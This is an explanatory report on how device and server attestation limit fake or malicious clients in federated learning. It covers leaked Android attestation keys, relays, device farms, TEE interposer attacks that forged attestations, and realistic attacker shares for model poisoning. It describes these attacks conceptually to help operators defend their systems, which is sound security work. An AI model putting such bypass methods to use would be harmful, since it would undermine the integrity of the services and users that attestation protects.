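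Apple's App Attest also starts with a challenge and a key in secure hardware, but the phone then sends data about itself to Apple, whose server checks the data and issues the attestation. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the operator then checks that the certificates lead to Apple's root, that the attestation contains a hash computed from the challenge, that the app's identifier matches, and that the key's usage counter starts at zero. From iOS 27, the attestation also includes the app's version and how the app reached the phone, so the operator can accept only copies from the App Store.

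The operator's checks don't include the iPhone's boot state or patch level, but on Macs they include a policy showing that two of the main protections against modified system software were on.

Once a phone has an attested key, it can sign individual requests with it. Apple calls these signatures assertions. In federated learning, the signed request could contain the model update and the round's challenge. Each assertion has a counter that must exceed the previous one, so the same request won't work twice.

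| | Android key attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the device | The operator's server | Google | Apple |
| Operating system state | Boot state and boot key | Basic, device or strong level | Not reported on iPhones |
| Security updates | Month of latest patch | Within the past year, at the strong level | Not reported |
| App identity | Name, version and signing certificate | Google's verdict on the app | Developer and app identifiers, plus version from iOS 27 |

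Apple advises developers against blocking users outright over a suspicious result, since mistakes lock out legitimate customers. A federated learning operator can be stricter, because a phone that fails attestation can skip training while its owner keeps using the app, such as a keyboard.

### Why Google attested phones in 2019

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gave an early description of attestation in Google's production system. It reported that the system worked across tens of millions of Android phones. Tens of thousands might be available at once, and the server typically selected a few hundred for a round.

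"Towards Federated Learning at Scale: System Design" describes a system in which phones take part anonymously, so it can't rely on user accounts to keep attackers out. Instead, it uses Android's remote attestation to help ensure that "only genuine devices and applications participate in FL". Attestation still works with secure aggregation, which the system also supports, because unlike similarity checks it doesn't need to inspect updates.

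Android's attestation keys suit an anonymous system because many phones share the same key, and its signature doesn't identify one phone. Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explained that manufacturers had to install one of these "batch" keys from Google on each device with Android 8.0 or later. Android can also optionally attest to a phone's serial number, which could help an organization recognize its own devices but would remove the anonymity needed here.

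Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They explicitly left out of scope content farms that use uncompromised phones to steer a model. All those phones would pass attestation. Their short passage on attestation describes a design decision and gives no figures for how many phones were turned away or how many attackers got through.

Apple's 2026 guidance on App Attest gives the example of a student who modifies a quiz app to send false answers to the server. App Attest could help the server reject those answers, but not answers that the student copied from a friend and entered in the real app. It could similarly help a federated learning server reject a poisoned update from a modified app.

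### When the server attests itself to the phones

Google's later federated learning designs use attestation heavily, but mostly so that the server can prove to phones, or to parties acting for them, what it will do with their data.

Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* describes one such design. Each phone encrypts and uploads its update. A program called the Aggregator runs inside a TEE in a data center and must attest itself to outside coordinators before it can get the keys to decrypt the updates. It then caps each update's length, combines the updates and adds noise for differential privacy. According to Google's *On-Device Personalization*, the purpose is to let people's devices control their data even after it leaves the phone.

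None of the 13 steps listed for a training round includes attestation by the phone. That doesn't rule out a check elsewhere in the software, but the attestation the design describes would succeed even if an attacker owned every phone in the round.

The design is also no longer an option for developers. Google announced that it would retire On-Device Personalization and several other privacy technologies, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*).

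*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) extends server attestation with a system in which a phone can check that the server runs published code and that only approved computations can use the phone's data. The phone encrypts its data, and a service inside a TEE releases the keys only for those computations.

Eichner and colleagues say their design can withstand Sybil attacks, by which they mean attacks on privacy by whoever runs the server. This doesn't solve the wider problem of fake clients. Suppose a rule requires every published total to combine data from 1,000 people. A dishonest operator could add one real person's value to 999 invented zeros, and the total would reveal that person's value. Differential privacy prevents this by capping each person's contribution and adding noise to the total. The guarantee is meant to hold for an honest person even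 if all the other participants are fake.

The privacy guarantee therefore holds however many clients are fake, and attesting the server doesn't limit their number. If 999 of 1,000 clients were malicious, the server could run the promised code, protect the one honest client's privacy and still produce a poisoned model.

Server attestation could indirectly improve robustness, because a TEE could run Krum or the trimmed mean on decrypted updates without showing them to the operator. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't allow this. The operator would still have to specify the expected number of attackers.

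### Attesting the training run itself

Device attestation can show that a phone has the right app, but an attacker might still interfere with the app while it runs. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose Sentinel, a system that provides evidence about the training run. They designed it for settings such as military sensors, where attackers may exploit software flaws to take over devices remotely.

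Some earlier systems ran part of the training inside a TEE, which usually has limited resources. Sentinel trains the model outside the TEE and runs a small program, the trusted training recorder, inside it. The operator adds instructions to the training code that send two kinds of information to the recorder.

The first is the program's control flow, the path it takes through its code. Training follows a predictable path. The program loads a batch of data, makes predictions, measures the error, calculates the gradients, updates the parameters and repeats. If an attacker redirects the program to a malicious routine for updating the parameters, the recorded path no longer matches the expected one.

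The second is how the program uses critical variables, because an attacker might follow the normal path but overwrite the finished update in memory. Sentinel makes the learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset read-only before training starts. The model's parameters, gradients and error must change during training, so Sentinel records how they change. For example, gradients must come from the backward pass, and parameters must change only in the optimizer step.

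At the start of each round, the server sends every client a new challenge. At the end, the TEE signs a hash of the challenge, the update and the two records. A client therefore can't attach a record of honest training to a different update or reuse a record from an earlier round. The server checks the signature and compares the records with what correct training would produce. If anything differs, it discards the update.

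Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead of three models on Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers. MobileNetV3 and the convolutional network classify images, and the LSTM classifies text. The table shows results for one pass over 256 training examples, averaged over 64 runs.

| Model and dataset | Time without Sentinel | Time with Sentinel | Size of record | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
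| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 118.69 KB | 6.21 ms |
| MobileNetV3, clothing images | 15.71 s | 18.70 s | 118.69 KB | 6.33 ms |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 16.49 KB | 2.66 ms |
| LSTM, film reviews | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 9.79 KB | 2.08 ms |

Across all the tests, including those with 64 and 128 examples, training took 8.7 to 20 percent longer and used less than 1 percent more memory. That seems acceptable for a device that trains while idle and charging. With a cohort of 5,000 and the largest records in the table, the server would receive about 593 megabytes of records and take about 32 seconds to verify them one at a time. The records roughly double in size when the number of training examples doubles, so longer training would add more overhead.

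In simulations with 100 clients, backdoor attacks never succeeded against Sentinel. These attacks either redirected the program or replaced its update, the two things Sentinel checks for, so the result mostly confirms that it works as designed. Zhang and colleagues also claim the highest accuracy against attacks meant to degrade the model, but their figures don't always support this. In one test on CIFAR-10 with evenly mixed data, the median reached 68.5 percent accuracy and Sentinel reached 67.2 percent.

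Sentinel would be harder to use on consumer phones than on an organization's own devices. Manufacturers usually control what runs in a phone's TEE, so a keyboard developer can't simply install a recorder there. The server also has to see each client's update to check the signature, which conflicts with secure aggregation unless the server verifies signatures inside a TEE.

The design also trusts the privileged code that protects the device's memory, so an attacker who controls that code could undermine the read-only protection. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to defend against physical attacks. That is reasonable for a remote attacker, but it is a serious limitation if the attacker owns the device.

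### What an honest attestation leaves open

Even if the hardware works perfectly and no key has leaked, attestation records omit several facts that affect the attacker's share of clients.

Attestation does not prove that the local data is true. Suppose someone wants a keyboard app to suggest a particular brand after the word "buy". They can install the genuine app on a genuine phone and type "buy" followed by the brand name thousands of times. The phone passes attestation, and the app trains correctly on what they typed.

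Zhang and colleagues say Sentinel mitigates data poisoning, but it can only stop an attacker from changing the dataset after the program has loaded it. Labels that were already wrong get the same protection as correct ones. The "data-only attacks" in their experiments also differ from data poisoning, because they alter values in the program's memory, including the update itself.

Attestation doesn't prove who owns a device or how many devices one person has. One attacker's 100 phones can produce the same attestations as 100 phones owned by 100 people, even with the per-phone limits described earlier. A serial number wouldn't prove ownership either, because it identifies the phone and not the person who controls it.

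The boot state shows that the phone started with approved software, but not whether malware took control afterward. GrapheneOS notes that the hardware-signed patch level is hard to falsify even after such a takeover, so the operator can at least require recent updates. But Android supplies the app identity, so malware that controls Android may be able to make one app look like another.

Malware can also leave the app alone and change its training data. Bonawitz and colleagues describe how each app keeps its training examples on the phone, for instance in a small database, and warn that malware may be able to reach data on the device. If malware rewrites the examples before training starts, the genuine app produces a poisoned update, and even a perfect record of the training run would show nothing wrong.

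### What the attacker has to pay for

If attestation is sound and the number of clients per phone is limited, an attacker has to buy, rent or compromise a genuine phone for each additional client. The earlier estimate of $1 per fake client then no longer applies, although an attacker who buys phones can reuse them for other attacks or sell them afterward.

Compromised phones also become harder to use, because malware that modifies the operating system would fail the boot check. The attacker needs either malware that leaves the operating system unmodified or the owner's cooperation. Attestation therefore supports a claim about how much each client costs an attacker, which the operator still has to combine with an estimate of how much the attacker would spend.

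Attesting the training run also limits what each client can do. An attacker with 1,000 genuine phones can't multiply their updates by 100, because the recorded calculation wouldn't match. The attacker can still choose the training data, so data poisoning becomes the practical attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that data poisoning restricts what an update can contain but requires much less access to the device. An operator that attests training should therefore expect weaker attacks from each malicious client, but can't assume there will be fewer malicious clients.

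## How does device attestation fail?

Device attestation, combined with a limit on clients per phone, should force an attacker to obtain a genuine phone for every client. Attackers can get around this in several ways, some of which yield far more clients than others.

| Failure | Clients the attacker gains | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| An attestation key leaks | As many as the attacker can enroll | Google revokes the key |
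| A chip or phone model has a flaw | Depends on which keys the flaw exposes | A patch, or a rule that rejects the model |
| A genuine phone answers for other devices | As many as the operator allows per phone | A strict limit per phone |
| Someone runs a farm of genuine phones | One or more per phone, up to the limit | Only the cost of the phones |

### One leaked key, many clients

A phone's attestation key signs the record that describes each new key an app creates. An attacker who copies the attestation key to a laptop can sign records for phones that don't exist and claim any boot state or patch level. The signatures are valid, so the server accepts the records until Google revokes the key.

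A phone's attestation key should never leave its hardware. Manufacturers often deliver the key as an encrypted file that only one phone can decrypt. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that leaks happen when a manufacturer or supplier uses unencrypted keys meant for testing on phones it sells. Google's certification rules forbid this, but automated tests can't reliably detect it, so Google partly depends on audits and manufacturers' own assurances.

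A-SIT Plus, which makes attestation software, argues that leaked keys have little effect on most services. To use them, criminals who spread malware widely would need a steady supply of keys that Google hasn't revoked yet, and they have easier options. Leaked keys matter most when the attacker controls the devices and the service uses attestation to decide whom to admit. Both conditions hold when an attacker enrolls fake clients in federated learning.

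When Barnes and Willden introduced Google's revocation list on the Google Security Blog in 2019, they wrote that Google must revoke leaked keys immediately. Under its current policy, however, Google typically revokes a key within several days of discovering the leak, and may take longer if many phones depend on the key or if it can securely give those phones new keys.

An attacker can also use a leaked key until someone discovers the leak. Google finds leaks by analyzing attestation data, spotting publicly posted keys, and receiving reports from researchers. According to A-SIT Plus, community reports suggest that openly traded keys last from a few days to a couple of weeks. This evidence is anecdotal, and a key that one attacker keeps private and uses sparingly could last longer.

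An attacker can do damage within a few days. To enroll 22,000 fake phones in five days, they would need to enroll 4,400 a day. A cross-device training job typically takes one to ten days, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, so the job could finish before Google revokes the key. Revocation also doesn't remove poisoned updates that the server has already combined into the model.

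An operator that checks the revocation list only at enrollment would keep fake clients even after Google revokes the attestation key they used. To remove them, it has to store each client's certificates and check them against the list again before each round. It could also count how many clients depend on each attestation key, since a sudden rise under one key might reveal a leak before Google acts.

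When Google revokes an attestation key, every phone that shares the key fails the check, including those of honest users. If 100,000 of ten million enrolled phones shared a leaked key, revoking it would remove 1 percent of the operator's enrolled clients.

### Google's response

The most important change is Remote Key Provisioning, which the Android Developers Blog (2022) announced as an option in Android 12. The factory no longer installs a private attestation key and records only a public key from the phone. The phone later receives short-lived certificates over the internet. Google says the leaks affect only the older method, and that under the new one it can revoke a single device's key without affecting others. The new method removes the factory files that leaked, but it can't protect a phone whose secure hardware an attacker has broken.

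The rollout took longer than planned. In 2022, Google intended to make the new method mandatory in Android 13. According to Google's current documentation, the new method is the only one for phones that launch with Android 16. For Android 15, A-SIT Plus describes it as required, while Google lists it as optional in its developer documentation.

Google also replaced the root certificate between February and April 2026, following the schedule in its documentation. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that remotely provisioned phones have used only the new root since April 10.

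The new root doesn't stop leaked factory keys from working, because older phones still depend on the old root. But it does help an operator identify clients that use factory keys, because a certificate chain that ends at the old root should now come from either a phone with a factory-installed key or someone using a leaked one.

Since May 2025, Google's Play Integrity has required hardware-backed evidence for every device verdict on phones running Android 13 or later. On older versions, it relies on such evidence only in part. Google says operators can get similar assurance from both groups by accepting the device level on Android 13 or later and requiring the strong level on older versions.

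The changes also affect limits on clients per phone. On Android 13 or later, optional signals such as recent device activity and device recall now work only if Google Play installed or updated the app. Google estimated that this would cut the number of responses with optional signals by about 7 percent. An operator that uses device recall to limit enrollment must decide whether to turn away phones that don't provide it.

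| Older phones | What the changes leave open |
|---|---|
| Launched before Android 7.0 | They have no hardware attestation that leads to Google's root |
| Have factory-installed keys | A leaked key works until Google revokes it |
| Run Android 12 or older | A device verdict may depend on weaker evidence |

### Flaws in phones' secure hardware

A flaw in secure hardware, or in the software that runs on it, can expose every phone of the same design. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, USENIX Security 2022) reported several design flaws in how Samsung phones protected keys inside the TEE, the processor's isolated area. The peer-reviewed paper estimated that about 100 million phones were affected.

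According to Vumetric's *100 Million Samsung Galaxy Phones Affected with Flawed Hardware Encryption Feature* (2022), the affected phones included the Galaxy S8, S9, S10, S20 and S21, and Samsung has since fixed the flaws. To exploit them, an attacker first needed root privileges (full control of Android). This is a real obstacle for malware on someone else's phone, but less of one for an attacker who owns it.

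When a flaw lets an attacker extract keys from a phone, the number of clients the attacker gains depends on which key it exposes. If it exposes the key that one app created at enrollment, all copies of that key together count as one client, provided the server treats each key as one client. If it exposes the attestation key, the attacker needs only one phone of the affected model to attest any number of fake clients.

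A patch protects honest owners, and the operator can require it by checking the patch level in the attestation record. But an attacker who has the attestation key can write any patch level into the record. After a serious break, the operator may have to reject every device of that model, including those of honest owners, until Google can replace or revoke the affected keys.

### Physical attacks on data-center hardware

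Hospitals and banks are more likely to train on servers than on phones. Server processors from Intel and AMD can run a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the server's owner can't read, and can attest to the software inside it. Vendors call this confidential computing. Nvidia offers a version for its graphics processors (GPUs).

In 2025, researchers broke these protections with three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three place a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its slot. The Intel and AMD systems encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, TEE.fail uses these repeated values to work out secrets, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same memory location.

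| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | $50 to $1,000 | Physical access to the server |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Brief physical access to the motherboard |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |

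The range for WireTap comes from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), which gives one range for both WireTap and Battering RAM. The teams showed that these attacks were much cheaper than people had assumed. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, while they built theirs from secondhand parts. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM among the papers of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

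TEE.fail had the most serious consequences for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel server's key for certifying attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the server as fully up to date. They could then sign false attestations for machines with no protection. An attacker who extracts the key from one server can therefore attest any number of others, just as an attacker with one leaked phone key can attest any number of phones.

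Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU itself. A remote verifier checks an Intel report on the virtual machine together with an Nvidia report on the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The team could forge the Intel report, and they presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing both checks.

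*TEE.fail* reports extracting signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers, but it doesn't report forging AMD attestations. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged them on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. They recovered the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, which let them forge reports for any firmware version. Their attack needed full control of the server's software and firmware but no physical access. The paper is a preprint, but AMD has acknowledged the first of the two flaws the attack uses.

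Intel and AMD don't plan to defend against the 2025 attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain outside what its technology is designed to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and rules out mitigations. But AMD has made exceptions, such as the firmware updates it offers in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* against another physical attack that it also considers out of scope. Changing the memory encryption would require new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

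Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider to guard the building. It makes much less sense when a hospital attests a server in a building it owns, because a malicious administrator there has all the access that TEE.fail requires. A hospital that rents space must also trust the hosting company. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that data-center maintenance staff, for example, could carry out the attack, and that it leaves no trace.

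How much a forged attestation affects the attacker's share of clients depends on how the operator admits clients. Suppose ten hospitals take part under signed contracts, each with one credential. A hospital that forges its attestation is still one client in ten, but it can now run altered training code and send any update it likes, where before it could only poison its data. An operator that relied on attestation to prevent model poisoning must treat that hospital as fully Byzantine.

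If valid attestation is all a newcomer needs to join, one extracted key can supply an unlimited number of clients. Some blockchain networks admit members this way, and Chuang and colleagues attacked several blockchain applications. They report that such projects have started to check whether a server is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. For hospitals, a list of approved processors would prevent one broken server from posing as 100 clients, but it wouldn't constrain a hospital that attacks its own approved server.

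### Genuine devices working for an attacker

An attacker can get fake clients past attestation, without breaking it, by having a genuine device answer for them. In this attack, called a relay, a fake client passes the server's challenge to a genuine phone, which creates a valid attestation and sends it back. The challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attestation is new and everything it states about the phone is true. The server wrongly assumes that the phone it checked is the device that will train.

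The number of fakes is then the number of genuine phones times the enrollments the operator allows per phone. If the limit is one, a relay gives the attacker no more clients than enrolling each phone normally, though the fakes can still run altered software. Requiring the attested key to sign every update doesn't prevent this if the genuine phone signs whatever the attacker sends.

GrapheneOS recommends pinning, in which the server stores a key from each phone and requires the same key in later attestations. This prevents someone with a leaked attestation key from impersonating a phone that has already enrolled. It doesn't stop them from enrolling new fake phones, because the server has no earlier key to compare those with.

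In a device farm, one person runs many genuine phones with the official app. Google can't revoke anything, because no key has leaked and every phone's attestation is accurate. Google says it automatically changes a device's verdict when it sees excessive activity or signs of key compromise. That might catch a phone that supplies attestations for hundreds of others, but a farm phone that trains once a night would look much like any other phone.

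Farm phones also have more influence than their share of enrollment suggests, because a farm can keep every phone ready all night. Google's 2019 design left such farms out of scope, and the later changes to keys and verdicts don't address them either.

### Apps that don't check

Attestation has no effect if the server never requests it. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) measured how many Android apps use Google's attestation services. They collected 125,421 apps from Google Play in April 2025 and searched their code for Play Integrity and its predecessor, SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025.

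| Type of app | Apps | Neither service | Only SafetyNet | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (over a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Banking apps that contained only the defunct SafetyNet outnumbered those that contained Play Integrity three to one. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the SafetyNet-only apps either don't use it for anything essential or let users through when the check fails. A federated learning server that let clients through when the check failed would admit every fake client during an outage.

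They then examined the code of 7,323 apps that contained the Play Integrity library and found no code that used it in 1,042 of them. Of the other 6,281 apps, 142 used it only in the developer's own code, 1,721 only in code from other companies, and 4,418 in both. The paper's introduction says most references to Play Integrity are solely in third-party code, but its own counts show this for only about a quarter of the apps that contain the library.

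This third-party code often protects someone else's server. Google's login and anti-bot tools account for much of it. A keyboard app could therefore contain Play Integrity because its login tool uses it, while the app's federated learning server accepts any client.

About 94 percent of apps that use Play Integrity include at least one further protection, such as checking for root access. Banking apps without Play Integrity were less likely to have these protections than those with it, so developers don't seem to be using them as a substitute.

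MacDonald and Herwig searched the apps' code but didn't observe the apps running, so they can't tell whether a server acts on the verdicts. They also didn't look for direct use of Android's key attestation. *KeyDroid* (2025) looked for it and found that apps request an attestation certificate for only 0.98 percent of the keys they create in Android's key storage. It cites a 2021 scan of 112,886 apps that found five using key attestation.

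None of these samples consists of federated learning clients, and many ordinary apps have little need for attestation, so the figures don't measure how many federated learning systems attest their clients. But they show that an operator can't assume its app uses attestation just because the platform offers the service or the app contains the library.

### When honest phones fail the check

Attestation can also raise the attacker's share of clients by shutting out honest users. For example, an app that relies on Play Integrity can exclude people who use GrapheneOS. An operator that trusts GrapheneOS could admit them with little loss of security by checking key attestation directly and accepting GrapheneOS's boot keys.

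Checking hardware attestation directly can exclude honest users too. According to GrapheneOS, some low-quality phones shipped with broken hardware attestation but still pass Play Integrity. It suggests accepting a phone that passes either check. This would keep those users, but it would also let an attacker choose whichever check is easier to defeat.

A stricter rule reduces the attacker's share of clients only if it removes a larger fraction of the fakes than of the honest clients. With H honest clients and m fakes, the ratio of fakes to honest clients is m / H. If the rule removes a fraction x of the honest clients and a fraction y of the fakes, the ratio becomes m(1 − y) / [H(1 − x)], which is smaller than m / H only if y is greater than x.

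In the earlier example, 198,000 honest phones and 22,000 fakes are available one night, so the attacker controls 10 percent of the available clients. Suppose a rule that requires recent security updates excludes 14.5 percent of the honest phones. The attacker's share falls to 6.1 percent if the rule also excludes half of the fakes, but rises to 11.5 percent if it excludes none of them.

A rule that requires a recent patch level could remove most of the fake clients run on a farm of old, cheap phones. It would remove none of those created with a leaked key, because the attacker can write a recent patch level into every attestation record. An operator that tightens its rules after a key leak could therefore make its position worse, unless the new rule also excludes the leaked key.

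Requiring remotely provisioned keys would exclude leaked factory keys, but also every honest person whose phone has a factory-installed key. A-SIT Plus considers the requirement reasonable for services that need high assurance. It also warns against assuming that every factory key can leak, since many manufacturers protected theirs properly.

An operator can accept these phones but limit how many take part in each round. Google suggests treating devices differently according to how far the developer trusts them, and a federated learning server can do this when it selects a cohort. Suppose it gives at most five of the 50 places in each round to phones whose certificates lead to the old root. An attacker could then use leaked factory keys to get at most five malicious clients into a round, however many it enrolled. Honest owners of older phones would contribute less often, and the limit wouldn't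 stop farms or relays that use newer phones.

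## What share could an attacker realistically hold?

Published figures for an attacker's share of clients range from 0.01 percent to 50 percent. The lowest come from an estimate of what it would cost to attack a very large phone service. Most of the high ones are settings that researchers chose to stress-test an attack or a defense. None of the figures is based on a count of malicious clients in a running system. The low ones make sense only for services of a certain size.

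### The case for 0.01 percent

Shejwalkar and colleagues found in a 2021 literature review that leading attack papers assumed an attacker controlled up to 25 percent of clients, and defense papers assumed up to 50 percent. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, 25 percent would be 250 million phones. For phone services, Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed much lower limits of 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. The limit for data poisoning is higher because data poisoning requires less access to each phone.

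These ranges come from Google's published description of its own system, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, and discussions among experts at a Google workshop. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research, so they knew such systems well but also had a stake in the answer.

Shejwalkar and colleagues support their claim with an argument about cost. An attacker who wants to poison updates on many phones can buy phones for about $25 each and root them, pay for access to phones that someone else has already infected, or build a new botnet by compromising a popular app or software kit. The attacker must then keep the phones hidden from anti-malware and attestation services, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. They point out that such engineers could make money more directly by stealing logins, committing ad fraud or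 spreading ransomware.

That last point applies only to attackers who want money. The same paper notes that a rival company might gain from making a competitor's model slightly worse, and a rival would not be choosing between poisoning and ransomware.

The estimates also exclude Sybils. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems are "adequately protected" against them, and argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Their percentages therefore describe the attackers who remain after enrollment checks have worked, so an operator can't cite them as evidence that its own checks work.

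### What happened at those shares

The team tested these shares on three simulated services. The table gives accuracy in percent under plain averaging, taken from the paper's introduction. The last column shows how many clients 0.01 percent would be.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% | Clients in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 | 3.4 |
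| CIFAR-10 (images) | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 0.1 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 | 0.5 |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The same paper's introduction gives FEMNIST losses of 10 points for model poisoning and 2 for data poisoning, but its results section gives about 2 and 5. The CIFAR-10 and Purchase figures for model poisoning amount to a fraction of a client, so they can't describe a fixed group of attackers. The simulation may have drawn attackers at random in each round.

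Attackers were also rarely selected. On FEMNIST the server chose 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so with 0.01 percent of clients compromised, only two or three of the 25,000 selections would be attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the many rounds in which the server selects no compromised client. But they also note that under plain averaging a single selected attacker can ruin the model completely. They measured damage by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that trained well and then collapsed would still have scored well.

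Larger cohorts are more likely to include an attacker. If attackers control 0.01 percent of clients, a round with 5,000 clients, the top of the usual range, has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^5,000) of including at least one. Even with 50 clients per round, the chance of including an attacker at least once in 1,000 rounds is 99 percent. So a low share of attackers doesn't make plain averaging safe against model poisoning.

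A small share of compromised clients usually does little damage if the operator limits the length of updates or uses a robust aggregation rule. With 1 percent of clients compromised, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point under a length cap, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent compromised, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points under the length cap. Limiting how much data each client could train on also made data poisoning nearly harmless.

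These tests cover only attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy. Backdoors and other targeted attacks can succeed with far fewer clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one attacker made the model misclassify a chosen example every time when the server used plain averaging.

### Later figures

Papers since 2021 have mostly continued to assume higher shares. Cao and Gong, and Mozaffari and colleagues, dispute the low estimates, arguing that fake clients, with or without a few compromised ones, cost much less than compromised phones. Their argument doesn't contradict an estimate that assumes fake clients are kept out, but it makes that assumption more important.

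In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) include a table of practical settings for production systems, which they credit to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but they list the limit for data poisoning as 10 percent, a hundred times the original. They simulated 100 clients, and the server chose ten per round. The malicious clients used correctly labeled data but trained on the hardest examples more often, which made the model worse at examples it had not seen. With ten malicious clients, a small CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 59.1 to 39.8 percent. With five, it fell by 8.6 points. When ten attackers faced FLTrust, a defense that compares each update with one the server computes on its own small dataset, accuracy fell by 9 points.

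A system of 100 clients is too small to test an attacker share of 0.1 percent, because one client is already 1 percent. The attack also changes how the training program picks its examples, so it needs altered software. That makes it closer to model poisoning as defined here, for which the original limit was 0.01 percent. It would be hard to carry out on a phone that had to prove it was running the genuine app.

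Testing at high shares is so common that even Shejwalkar has done it. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses and criticized their tests. About 30 percent of the papers used only MNIST, a digit dataset on which almost any defense looks good, and 40 percent used simplistic attacks. Its own model poisoning experiments used a malicious share of 20 percent, 2,000 times the 2021 estimate, so that the results could be compared with earlier studies that used the same share.

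*XFED* tested attacks in which 1 to 30 percent of clients were malicious. In a simulated phone system with 10,000 clients and 100 per round, its attack on a defense called SignGuard scored 22.47 on the paper's measure of damage when 5 percent of clients were malicious. At 20 percent, the score was 73.22, and the paper describes the model as nearly unusable.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to updating the 2021 argument in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They agree that small shares fit practice better, because controlling many phones is expensive, and they criticize attacks that need 20 to 50 percent. Their own tests still used shares of 1 to 10 percent. Under more realistic conditions, several attacks became unstable or visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators whose security features they listed,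 only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, had a robust aggregation rule. That weakens the reassuring results above, most of which depend on such a rule or at least a length cap.

| Source | Share of clients | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2021 | 0.1% (data), 0.01% (model) | Expert judgment about very large phone services |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 10% | Stated limit for data poisoning |
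| Khan and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | Convention, for comparison with earlier work |
| *XFED*, 2026 | 1–30% | Test range |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 1–10% | Test range, with the lower end considered more realistic |

Tests in which an attacker controls 20 percent of clients help show when a defense breaks, but they aren't evidence that anyone could reach that share. The 2021 figures are the only ones in the table supported by an argument about cost.

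### What a budget buys

The 2021 figures are percentages, but an attacker pays per phone, so the same percentage costs more on a larger service. At $25 per phone, 0.01 percent of a billion-phone service is 100,000 phones and costs $2.5 million. The same share of a million-phone service is 100 phones and costs $2,500, which a student could afford. An attacker willing to spend $2.5 million on the smaller service would get far more than 0.01 percent.

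An attacker who adds 100,000 bought phones to a population of H honest clients controls 100,000 / (H + 100,000) of the total.

| Honest clients | Share held by 100,000 added phones |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

An operator should therefore reuse the budget and recalculate the percentage for its own service. People can debate whether anyone would spend more than $2.5 million to poison a particular model, and that budget would buy a different share of each service.

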